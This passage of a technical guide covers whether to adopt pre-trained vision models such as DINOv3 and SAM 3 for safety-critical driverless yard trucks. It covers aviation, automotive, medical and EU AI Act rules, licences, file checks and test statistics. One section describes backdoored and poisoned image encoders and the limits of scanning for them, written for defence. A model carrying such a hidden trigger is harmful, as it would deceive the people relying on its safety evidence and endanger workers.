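| LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15 | Tests and description of the trained model | Apply | Apply | Apply unless the model comes as a verified package |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Conversion for the target computer | Apply | Apply | Apply only if the model needs conversion |
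| IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Tests of the converted model | Apply | Apply | Apply |

On either reuse route, the company must also assess the impact of reusing the model before building it into a system. The unused-function objective could matter for SAM 3.1, which accepts almost any noun phrase. An operator that needed only the prompt "person" would have to deactivate the model's other functions.

The objectives that a supplier's documents may satisfy are demanding. LM-05 requires records of the training, including loss and error curves. LM-07 requires evidence that the training is reproducible. LM-11 requires an analysis of how the result changes when the training images, labels or random starting weights change. The direct way to do this analysis is to train the model several times, which few integrators could afford for a network the size of DINOv3, even if they had its 1.689 billion images.

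If the supplier's documents fall short, the company seeking approval becomes responsible for these objectives, though it usually knows less about the training than the supplier does. An integrator should therefore check the documents against LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11 before choosing a model, because it may have no practical way to fill a gap later.

For transfer learning, all 15 objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply, and EASA does not offer the same general credit for the supplier's documents. Its section on transfer learning leaves open whether, for example, evidence of reproducible training must cover the original pre-training or only the further training. If only the further training counts, the terminal's engineers could freeze DINOv3, train the head on yard images several times and compare the results. If pre-training counts too, they would also need evidence about Meta's training, and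 adapting a model could be harder to justify than using it unchanged. An applicant would have to settle this with the authority early.

One objective is difficult on every route. LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. EASA gives a classic formula. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the gap *G* between the two error rates satisfies:

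*G* < √{ [ *d* log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*) ] / *n* }

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern the family of models can fit. Suppose *d* is 1 million, which would be low for a network with tens of millions of parameters, and the engineers have 10 million images. With *δ* at 0.05, the formula limits the gap to 55 percentage points, which is useless for a target of 1 miss in 1,000. To lower that limit to 0.1 points, they would need about 17 trillion images, roughly 10,000 times DINOv3's training set.

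EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks. It points to bounds based on testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. A builder has little advantage here, since an adopter can record test footage just as well.

EASA also limits how critical the component may be. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, EASA's limit is level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to obtain. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, but a head for detecting people would learn from labelled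 ones, and it is not obvious which limit would apply to the two combined.

### What the newer aviation documents change

None of the newer European documents has yet replaced this division between the routes. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03 is a draft that companies could comment on until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026) mentions no change to the rules on reused models.

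EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, give Issue 02 as the starting point. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

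Industry groups in Europe and the United States are still writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives mid-2027 for the supporting report and worked examples.

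The 2025 presentation covered the standard's seventh draft, which applied only to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. The presentation did not mention reused models, so EASA's Issue 02 remains the most specific guide for an aviation company that wants to use one.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace got the FAA to agree on the evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and how the company collected it, the training procedure, and the test results. A company that had downloaded its network could provide the description and the test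 results, but might have little to say about the training data or procedure.

### Road vehicles, medical devices and machinery

Other industries have long dealt with inherited software, and most of their rules for it predate foundation models. The rules generally allow a manufacturer to use a component it did not write, as long as the manufacturer can specify what the component must do and show that it does so.

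For road vehicles, part 8 of ISO 26262 describes how to qualify an existing software component. Engineers state its requirements and test it in normal operation and under fault conditions. The qualification holds only while the component stays unchanged, so a qualified model would need qualifying again after fine-tuning. A vision backbone is also hard to qualify by itself because its features have no specified correct value, so engineers would have to qualify the complete detector.

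At the highest integrity level, D, the standard also requires a measure of how much of the component's code the tests exercise. This measure is of very little use for a neural network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test could achieve full coverage. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI more directly by calling for an assurance argument and for control of the data throughout development. An adopter has the same gaps in its evidence under this specification as under AMLAS.

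IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for generally available software that its developer did not make for a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. A downloaded vision model fits that description well. For all but the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer must specify the functions and performance it needs from the component and the hardware that the component requires. It must also check any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. Suppliers of conventional software often publish such a list, but a model card may contain only a general paragraph on limitations.

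The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in its guidance on off-the-shelf software, which it revised in 2023. For higher-risk devices, it recommends that the manufacturer audit how the supplier developed the software, and warns that the software may be unsuitable if no audit is possible. An organisation that releases a model on a public website is unlikely to let every user audit its development. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify any pre-trained model, how they obtained it and the data used to pre-train it.

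Driverless yard trucks would probably count as machinery under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An operator could argue that a model whose weights stay fixed after installation does not evolve, while an assessor might reply that its behaviour came from learning. The truck supplier would need to know which interpretation applies before deciding whether it could assess the camera model itself.

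### What an open-source supplier owes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that puts the complete system on the market. Article 25 normally requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers who release a component to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The act encourages exempt suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards but does not require it.

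An integrator that downloads an open-source vision encoder may therefore have no legal right to information about how the encoder was trained, even though it must document its own system. The exemption does not transfer the waived duties to anyone who could fulfil them. It also depends on the licence, which may not count as free and open-source if it restricts who may use the published weights or for what purpose.

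Most vision encoders are probably not general-purpose models under the act, though this is partly a matter of interpretation. The act defines such a model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which might describe DINOv3. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a narrower indication, though not a strict rule, that a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate text, speech, images or video from a prompt. An encoder that only produces features, or a segmenter that only produces outlines, does not meet the second condition.

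Even if an open-source model did count as general-purpose, its supplier would be exempt from much of the documentation for integrators, provided it published the weights and information about the architecture and use. The supplier would still have to publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. The summary could help an integrator, but a public summary would be unlikely to show whether the data contained dock workers in fog.

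The main duties for high-risk systems now start later than the act first provided. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. In aviation, the act instead works through changes to aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is part of that process.

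### Whether a safety case can rest on learned perception

All these rules depend on engineers assembling enough evidence about a learned component, and some safety specialists doubt that they can. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI with the traditional process for critical systems such as aircraft flight control. In that process, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system works, verify that the implementation meets the requirements, and bring the argument together in an assurance case.

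Machine learning undermines specification and verification because nobody understands in detail how a trained network will act in every situation. Foundation models also complicate hazard analysis, at the beginning of the process. Their developers do not know where others will use them, so the application developer has to analyse the hazards of the setting, such as a container yard.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute the failures that did occur to requirements that did not address the hazards, and cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which a single faulty sensor could mislead an automatic control system. This history supports the traditional methods and shows how much would change if engineers replaced strong verification with a test score.

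They propose that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, another component should compensate, such as a guard that checks its behaviour at runtime and that engineers can verify thoroughly. They object to using further adjustment of the model as the safeguard, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

At the terminal, the laser scanner could be that guard, with a simple rule to brake for any object within a fixed distance. Its cost depends on how much credit the camera gets. If the safety case gave the camera no credit, the scanner alone would have to meet the joint target of 1 failure in 10 million encounters, which is 1,000 times stricter than its own allowance. It might also brake for every stray piece of cardboard. An operator with a limited budget therefore has a strong reason to claim some credit for the camera, and the dispute is about how much evidence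 that credit requires.

Under AMLAS, engineers can reduce the assurance burden on a learned component if conventional components provide redundancy, and the requirements should reflect that. EASA is more cautious and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. The operator would need to show what the scanner does when the camera fails, including in dust and spray that could cause both to fail.

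Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, are more optimistic about including learned models. They propose one safety case for the whole system, with separate parts for ethical trade-offs, the system and its models. For a model trained for one purpose, such as identifying pedestrians, the argument follows AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes from evaluations of its capabilities, independent audits and attempts to make it misbehave. In both cases, the argument for the model is part of a wider argument about the system's hazards and its controls, including redundancy, monitoring and human oversight.

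This answers part of the objection, since the case no longer depends on proving that one model is always right. It does not explain how to obtain the missing evidence about an inherited vision backbone. Habli and colleagues observe that existing safety cases for general-purpose models focus on dangerous capabilities and misuse rather than a particular place of use. The terminal operator would learn nothing about how well a model detects crouching workers from an evaluation of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

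Habli and colleagues also report doubts about safety cases in general. UK nuclear regulators introduced the approach in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Critics point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and Habli and colleagues accept that people often adopt them because they seem sensible. The review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case could become a paper exercise. A well-organised safety case that leaves out pre-training could fail in the same way.

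The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich takes a position between these. He holds that foundation models help but guarantees are impossible. The calculation for LM-04 illustrates how both can be true. A pre-trained backbone may well miss fewer people than one the operator trained itself. But neither comes with a useful mathematical limit on its errors in service, and a limit based on tests applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so one based on a thousand clear nights would not apply in a cloud of cement dust.

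The usual reply is that safety engineering has never required certainty. Engineers accept a brake with a known, very low failure rate, and could accept a camera model on the same terms if the test encounters represent the yard and failures occur at a steady rate. These conditions are harder to meet for a neural network than for a brake, because a change of lamps or jackets can make the network fail repeatedly without any part wearing out.

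The aviation authorities have in effect compromised by admitting learned components where failure has limited consequences and keeping them out of the most critical roles for now. For the terminal, the equivalent would be to claim that the camera model misses at most 1 person in 1,000 under stated conditions, and to rely on a separately justified scanner for the rest. If an inherited camera model were the only safeguard, it would have to meet the joint target by itself.

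## Deciding whether to adopt a particular pre-trained model

The terminal's engineers would need months to test whether a pre-trained camera model misses at most 1 person in 1,000. An engineer can measure the model's speed on the truck's computer in a few days, and a lawyer can read its licence in an afternoon. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and stop as soon as one rules the model out.

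### Questions that can settle the route

Six questions can settle the route before anyone compares particular models.

| Question | Points to building | Points to a pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| How much labelled data does the developer have? | Many encounters in every condition the system must handle | A few thousand images, or none from the new site |
| How varied will future sites be? | One site with fixed cameras and lamps | Several sites that look different |
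| What can the on-board computer run in time? | Only a very small detector | A backbone and head, with time to spare |
| Does the sensor resemble the pre-training images? | Thermal, radar or X-ray images | Ordinary colour photographs |
| Who can diagnose a fault? | A team that can search its training images and retrain | A team that can test a backbone and replace it |
| How long must the product last? | Longer than the developer can rely on a supplier's terms | No longer than the developer can maintain its own copy |

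The amount of labelled data often matters most. If labelling takes 30 seconds an image, 8,000 images take about 67 hours, while 500,000 take one person working full-time more than two years. With 8,000 images, a team can train a head on a pre-trained model, but it would struggle to train a whole network that copes with unfamiliar lamps and jackets.

Hardware limits are easy to check. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so a DINOv3 model with 29 million parameters needs 58 megabytes for its weights, and the largest, with 6.7 billion, needs 13.4 gigabytes. Alpamayo 2 Super needs 68 gigabytes before it processes any images, and NVIDIA warns that one optional navigation setting requires two processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory. The engineers need to measure speed on the truck's own computer, including its slowest frames. Given the half-second deadline, they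 could reject any model that takes longer than 100 milliseconds per frame.

Meta's practice suggests that the type of image matters. Alongside the DINOv3 models trained on web photographs, Meta released a separate backbone trained on satellite images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu et al., 2025) tests whether the web-trained features suit medical images, benchmarking the model on classification, segmentation and registration (aligning two scans of the same body part). A developer with an unusual camera should expect to run a similar trial.

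Before adopting a pre-trained model, an operator should know who would diagnose and fix its failures. Suppose a truck fails to detect a worker in a reflective rain cape. A team that trained its own model can search the training images for capes, add more and retrain. A team that adopted a pre-trained backbone can do the same for the head, but if the backbone gives the cape the same features as wet asphalt, the team has to fine-tune the backbone, replace it or ban the capes.

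### Comparing the model with the job

If the answers favour a pre-trained model, EASA's three reuse objectives are a good order in which to examine a candidate, even outside aviation. The impact assessment in RU-01 has six parts, and the terminal's engineers could decide after each one whether to stop.

| Part of RU-01 | What the engineers compare | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The model's output with the detector's needs | The output cannot locate a person |
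| Operational design domain | The supplier's tested conditions with those in the yard | The supplier excludes a condition that the yard cannot avoid |
| Performance | Results of a small trial with the requirement | The model does no better than a simple detector |
| Documentation | The supplier's records with those the assessor wants | The assessor will not accept other evidence for the missing records |
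| Licence | The permitted uses with the operator's plans | A term rules out the use or the sale |
| Development level | The rigour behind the model with the rigour its role demands | Nobody can supply the extra evidence |

A foundation model rarely comes with an operational design domain, so engineers have to piece one together from the supplier's documents, of which the model card is usually the most important. In its card for the C-RADIOv4 encoders, NVIDIA (2026) reports tests only at image sizes from 256 to 2,048 pixels, in steps of 16. A common camera format is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and 1,080 is not a multiple of 16, so engineers using that format would have to crop or pad every image and include that step in the component's requirements.

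NVIDIA's card also has the usual gaps. It names the training dataset and gives its size, 700 million images, but doesn't describe the places, cameras or kinds of people in it. The reported scores come from ImageNet and two general segmentation datasets, none of which measures missed people per encounter. The entry for measures against unwanted bias is "None". The entry for life-critical impact is "Not Applicable", which doesn't mean the model was found to be safe in a truck.

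Even basic facts can differ between documents. The card gives the two models' sizes as 431 million and 653 million parameters, while Ranzinger and colleagues give 412 million and 631 million in their technical report. The difference may be harmless, for example if the models' parts were counted differently. The engineers should find out whether both documents describe the same files before relying on either one's test results.

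Meta's card for DINOv3 is more informative. It reports performance gaps between regions and income groups, and recommends fine-tuning only as a last resort. But it does not state how many training images show dock workers at night. An operator can use supplier documents to reject a model, but can confirm that it is suitable only by testing it on images from the yard.

### What the licences allow

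RU-01 includes the licence, and EASA draws particular attention to licensing restrictions on off-the-shelf models. Meta publishes its vision models under its own terms, set out in the *DINOv3 License* (2025) and the *SAM License* (2025). Alpamayo 2 Super is licensed under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models that the Linux Foundation (2026) released on 28 May 2026.

| | DINOv3 | SAM 3 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
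|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Clauses on military, nuclear, espionage and weapons uses; no reverse engineering | The same | None |
| Passing the model on | Same terms, a copy of the licence and a "Built with DINOv3" notice | Same terms and a copy of the licence | A copy of the licence and any existing notices |
| Changes to the terms | Meta may amend them with immediate effect | The same | No provision for changes |
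| Lawsuits that end the licence | Claims that the model infringes the user's rights | The same | Claims that the model infringes a patent or copyright, except in response to a similar suit |
| Claims by third parties | The user must cover Meta | The same | No such duty |

The last row matters in safety-critical work because, if a truck injured someone and the victim sued Meta over the backbone, the operator would have agreed to cover Meta's losses. All three licences also disclaim any warranty that the model is fit for a particular purpose.

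Meta's limits on use are not entirely clear. Meta bars "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls" and lists military and nuclear uses as examples. A lawyer could read this as a ban on every military or nuclear use, or only on those that trade law already prohibits. The difference doesn't matter for most terminals, but one that loads military cargo or fuel for nuclear power stations would need to know which reading is correct before adopting the model.

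Redistribution terms apply when a company supplies the model to others. An operator that runs DINOv3 only in its own trucks just has to follow the terms itself. A manufacturer that sells trucks with a DINOv3 backbone is distributing the model, so it must also pass on Meta's terms and display the notice. The same could apply if a separate company ran the second terminal.

Changes to the licence are a risk for a long-lived product. Meta promises that new terms will be "similar in spirit", but anyone who keeps using the model accepts them. If the user breaches the licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. An operator could lose its trucks' camera model for legal reasons alone, so it needs a tested replacement or a way to run the trucks without the camera.

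The terms can also change between model generations. DINOv2 had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while DINOv3 has its own, as a participant in a data-science competition pointed out in *Is DINOv3 allowed to use?* NVIDIA has several licence documents with similar names. The C-RADIOv4 card links to the licence that NVIDIA (2024) issued that June, but a newer version is now online. Both versions let users own the models they derive and require them to include a notice file when they pass the original on. A separate agreement from NVIDIA (2026), dated 9 March, grants a perpetual and irrevocable licence but requires the user to cover third-party claims against the company. The operator should save the exact text that applied on the day of the download.

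C-RADIOv4 was trained to imitate DINOv3 and SAM 3, so Meta's licences for those models may also apply to it. Both licences cover "derivative works" without defining the term, and lawyers could disagree about whether it includes a model trained this way. NVIDIA explicitly allows developers to deploy models distilled from its own Alpamayo 2 Super without further permission. But OpenMDW-1.1 leaves users responsible for clearing any rights that other people hold in the material, so permissive terms do not guarantee that a model is free of such rights.

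The Linux Foundation wants OpenMDW-1.1 formally recognised as an open-source licence, and Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted it to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August. Recognition could have a drawback for integrators in the European Union, because it would strengthen a supplier's claim to the AI Act's open-source exemption from the duty to give integrators information.

Meta's ban on reverse engineering could also complicate the assurance work. EASA permits reverse engineering to produce missing records when a component has to meet a higher development level than before. Measuring the outputs of a published model is unlikely to breach Meta's terms, but the engineers should ask a lawyer before planning to analyze its internal workings in detail.

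### Functional analysis and unused functions

RU-02 calls for a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the component's requirements and architecture. For a backbone, the question is whether its features contain what the head needs. The engineers can test this before building a detector:

1. Photograph the same spots in the yard with and without a crouching worker.
2. Run the pairs of images through the frozen backbone and save the features.
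3. Train a small classifier on half of the pairs to tell which image contains the worker.
4. Test it on the other half, then repeat with a larger classifier and with features from earlier layers.

If none of the classifiers can tell the images apart, the backbone has probably discarded the information needed to do so, and the engineers should stop or consider fine-tuning. A good result is weaker evidence. For example, if all the photographs with workers were taken in the afternoon, the classifier may have learned to recognise shadows instead of workers.

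The analysis also shows which of a model's known limits matter. NVIDIA warns that C-RADIOv4 may fail to capture which way an object points, such as whether a traffic sign points left or right. This would be a serious defect if the head had to judge a worker's direction from a single image, but it may do no harm if the truck calculates direction from the worker's position in successive frames.

RU-03 calls for analyzing and deactivating the functions that the component does not need. Conventional software often has separate modules that engineers can remove or switch off. A general vision model has few such modules, since the weights it uses to recognize dogs and bicycles also help it recognize people. Deleting some of these weights would change the whole model, so the engineers would have to test it again.

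The engineers can still cut off access to many of the model's functions. If the truck uses SAM 3.1 only with the prompt "person", they can encode that word once, store the result and leave the text encoder off the truck. They can also remove the interface that accepts other prompts, discard outputs that no other software uses and reject boxes of impossible size. These measures do not remove what the model has learned, but each reduces the number of ways an unwanted function can affect the brakes.

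Some unwanted functions respond to the scene itself, so closing an interface does not stop them. Image-text models, for example, can react to words in an image as well as to objects. A container yard is full of lettering, and a monitor that checks for fog there might respond to the word "FOG" on the side of a container. Engineers cannot switch off this reading ability, but they can place words and pictures of people in test scenes and check that the output stays within its limits.

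If a model's unused functions can't be separated from the one the truck needs, the engineers have to argue that the unused functions are deactivated. They show that nobody can call those functions and test whether they interfere with the needed one. The assessor has to accept this argument as a substitute for removing code, so the engineers should ask the assessor about this before they invest in the model.

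### Checking the files

The engineers must also check that the files on the truck are the ones the supplier published. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing any part of the file changes the string. If the publisher lists the hash on its own site, anyone can check a copy against it. A digital signature goes further by tying the file to the holder of a private key. Neither method protects against a supplier that published a bad model.

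Unofficial copies make these checks necessary. Meta requires users to share their contact details before downloading the weights of *SAM 3.1*, and such requirements encourage other people to offer copies that can be downloaded without this step. Cubert's *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) shows how to offer a copy responsibly. It records the original hashes, includes the licence and provides a tool that checks the copy against both.

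Many developers publish models as .pt files, which can contain instructions that run when someone opens them. The safetensors format avoids this risk by storing only numbers and their labels. The publisher of *SAM3*, an unofficial copy that requires no registration, converted Meta's .pt file to safetensors. The new file is safer to open, but its hash cannot match Meta's. An engineer who wants the safer format should download the official file, convert it on an isolated computer and check that the numbers haven't changed.

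A safe weight format does not help if the model needs outside code. NVIDIA's instructions for C-RADIOv4 include turning on an option that runs code from the model's download page. Engineers should review that code, save a copy and load the model from that copy. Otherwise, a later change to the page could alter what runs on their machines.

A bill of materials for models keeps these details together. At the terminal, it would list each file's hash, source, licence and download date, along with the software versions, the known training data and any other models used in training. An engineer who later proposed SAM 3 as a monitor for a camera model built on C-RADIOv4 would see from the list that the two are related.

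The same record can link test results to the model file that was tested. Zhao proposes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that every safety claim should contain the property, the metric, the value, a description, the conditions and the evidence, including the hash of the exact model. If the terminal's engineers compress the camera model to make it faster, the hash changes, and they have to show which earlier claims still hold. Zhao demonstrated the framework with a prototype and a text-retrieval system, so its value for vision is untested, but a team could keep the basic record in a spreadsheet.

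### Poisoned and backdoored models

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Experiments since 2021 have shown that someone who controls the training of an image encoder can give it a backdoor, and that a head trained later on clean images can inherit it. Researchers have also influenced image-text models by tampering with well under 1 percent of the training data. These were laboratory attacks, so they show that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

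An operator cannot inspect a supplier's training process, but it can write down its assumptions about that process. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends that developers state and justify their security assumptions about every AI component they take from others, even if they cannot see how the supplier made it. The paper also distinguishes between degrees of control, since someone who can only add to a training dataset has less influence over the model than someone who can change the dataset at will.

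For DINOv3, the operator might assume that outsiders could not replace Meta's training images, but it could not rule out that they contributed some, because the images came from Instagram, where anyone can post. Meta kept only about a tenth of the images it started with, which makes any one post less likely to affect the model but does not screen for hostile images.

Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal a backdoor, since a backdoored model is designed to pass them. Screening tools search for small patterns that push the features of many unrelated images towards the same values. They can find simple triggers, but may miss one that depends on an unusual object or a combination of conditions. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test of a model's outputs will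 detect. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence in a safety case.

The laser scanner protects the terminal better, provided that it measures distance with conventional software, because a pattern on a jacket may fool a camera model but does not change how far away the worker is. At most sites, an accidental weakness, such as too few crouching workers in the training images, is probably a greater danger than sabotage, and neither a hash nor a backdoor scan would reveal it.

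### The terminal's decision

Suppose the operator has 8,000 labelled colour images from 2,000 encounters at the first terminal. It has none from the second, where the lamps are dimmer, and it hopes to open a third. It must support the trucks for ten years. Two of its engineers can train and test a head, but none of its staff has pre-trained a backbone. These facts and the results that follow are invented.

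The small dataset, varied sites and ordinary colour cameras all favour a pre-trained model. The engineers first try SAM 3.1 without further training, but reject it because it takes 350 milliseconds per frame on the truck's computer. A 29-million-parameter DINOv3 model with a detection head takes 60 milliseconds, so they continue evaluating it.

In the RU-01 assessment, the model's purpose and the type of image fit. The terminal handles no military or nuclear cargo. A partner company will run the second site, so the operator will give the partner the licence and display Meta's notice. The documentation is the weakest part because the operator cannot inspect the pre-training images. The assessor agrees to rely on tests instead, since the safety case claims only 1 miss in 1,000 for the camera under stated conditions and justifies the scanner separately. The engineers would not have gone further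 with the model if the assessor had refused.

For RU-02, the engineers photograph 400 pairs of scenes with and without a crouching worker, and hold back 200 pairs for testing. A classifier using only the backbone's last layer identifies the worker in 181 of the 200 test pairs. With features from several layers, it identifies the worker in 196, so the engineers design the head to use these features. The four remaining failures all show workers in dark jackets beside dark containers, and the engineers add more such scenes to the test plan.

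For RU-03, they discard the whole-image output, which the detector does not need, and test the remaining features with lettering and posters of people. They download the official weights, record their hash and scan for simple backdoors.

The engineers adopt the frozen DINOv3 backbone as a candidate and also train a small detector from random weights on the same 8,000 images. They will drop DINOv3 unless it misses clearly fewer people than the small detector in footage from the second terminal. Otherwise, the operator would be accepting Meta's terms and an uninspected training set for little benefit.

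### How one changed fact can reverse the decision

If the trucks had thermal cameras, building a small detector would be a better starting point than adopting DINOv3. Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so a worker may appear as a bright shape with little detail. The main reason for choosing DINOv3 was that it had been trained on ordinary photographs with varied lighting and weather, and there is little reason to expect the same advantage in thermal images. The gaps in its training records and the licence terms would still be drawbacks. The operator would have to collect and label thermal footage in either case, and a small detector might need relatively little of it where people stand out from a cooler background.

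Hot weather could weaken that argument, since a worker is harder to distinguish from warm asphalt. A short trial might also show that DINOv3 performs adequately on thermal images. But the operator would now need that result before choosing the model, whereas for colour cameras it already had evidence from driving tests.

Suppose instead that the cameras recorded colour and the operator already had 500,000 labelled images. Their value would depend on how the operator had collected them. If each encounter contributed 40 consecutive frames, the images would cover 12,500 encounters, or about a month of work at 400 encounters a day. A month might include no fog and only one season's clothing, so the original decision would stand.

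If each encounter contributed only four frames, the same number of images would cover 125,000 encounters, or more than ten months of work. With a good share of these from the second terminal, the operator could train a detector on the conditions it expects. The operator could also search the training images after a failure and repeat the training to see how much the results vary. A fine-tuned DINOv3 model might still miss slightly fewer people, but most operators would have good reason to prefer the purpose-built detector if it met the target, because they could explain it.

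That advantage depends on the weights training starts from. Many conventional detectors come with weights already trained on public images, and development tools often load them by default. An engineer who starts from those weights is adapting a pre-trained model, perhaps without noticing, and has to run the same checks on the downloaded file as on DINOv3.

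## Testing the component and the system around it

The terminal's engineers have a candidate, a small frozen DINOv3 backbone with a detection head trained on yard images. They must now show that it misses at most 1 person in 1,000, and that a truck using it stops for people. They can establish the miss rate in a few weeks by testing the camera model alone. Whether the truck stops also depends on the controller, the brakes and what the laser scanner does when the camera fails.

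### A test set the model has not seen

A model can score well on images it trained on and still fail on new ones. EASA therefore expects the test data for a safety-related application to share no data point with the training data, even when the model is off-the-shelf. This expectation appears in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that contains the DM, LM and IMP objectives. A team that adopted DINOv3 cannot compare its test files with the training files, as it could for a model it trained itself, because it has no access to most of the pre-training images.

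The best remedy is footage that the operator records after the model's release. For DINOv3, anything filmed in the yard in 2026 qualifies. The operator should keep this footage private and not send it to an outside labelling service that may store it, because a later model could then be trained on it.

New footage may still resemble the operator's own training images too closely. If the engineers split recordings between the training and test sets frame by frame, nearly identical pictures of one worker will end up in both. They should keep all the frames from each encounter, and preferably from each day, in the same set.

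A test set also loses its independence when engineers use it to choose or improve a model. Suppose ten candidates all miss exactly 1 person in 1,000, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. EASA warns that changing the data or training after a test may require a new test set. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the held-back data. In the stop-sign example from Hawkins, people outside the development team create the verification set.

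Engineers can also search for near-duplicates. They use an image encoder to turn the test and training images into features, find the training images closest to each test image, and inspect the closest pairs by eye. This works for the operator's own footage and for public collections. With DINOv3, the engineers could search the public part of the training data but not the Instagram posts. A match would prove that the sets overlap, but finding none would not rule out overlap with the Instagram posts. The encoder may also fail to match two photographs of the same scene if one is heavily cropped.

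This problem could easily arise in the stop-sign example, which takes a YOLO detector with weights from an autonomous truck and trains it further on images from German roads. Hawkins justifies reusing the weights because the two driving tasks are similar, but does not discuss whether the truck's training images overlap with the new verification set. An integrator who knew little about the truck model would need verification images recorded after that model was trained.

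### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the camera model misses each person with probability *p*, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it misses nobody in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers want this chance to be no more than 5 percent if the model only just fails the requirement. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

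For *p* = 0.001, *n* rounds up to 2,995. If the model finds everyone in 2,995 independent and representative encounters, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most 1 person in 1,000. At 400 encounters a day, the test takes about eight days, allowing for a few unusable recordings.

A good model can fail this test through bad luck, so the engineers may prefer a longer test that permits some misses. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a model whose true miss rate is 1 person in 5,000, a fifth of the maximum allowed.

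| Misses permitted | Encounters needed | Days at 400 a day | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 12 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 16 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 19 | 93% |

The engineers must choose a row before they start. If they planned for 2,995 encounters but would extend the test to 4,740 if they saw one miss, a barely unacceptable model's overall chance of passing would rise from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

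The upper limit on the miss rate also differs from the best estimate. Werling and colleagues add one to the misses and two to the encounters before dividing, so 2,995 encounters without a miss give an estimated miss rate of 1 in 2,997. The same data support both "probably about 1 in 3,000" and "at most 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence". The safety case should state which figure it uses, because multiplying the estimates for several sensors gives a much smaller number than multiplying their limits.

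The same formula shows why nobody can test the joint target of 1 in 10 million directly. Demonstrating it would take about 30 million encounters without a joint failure, or 205 years at this terminal. Even at a hundred terminals, it would take two years, and any important change to the software would restart the count.

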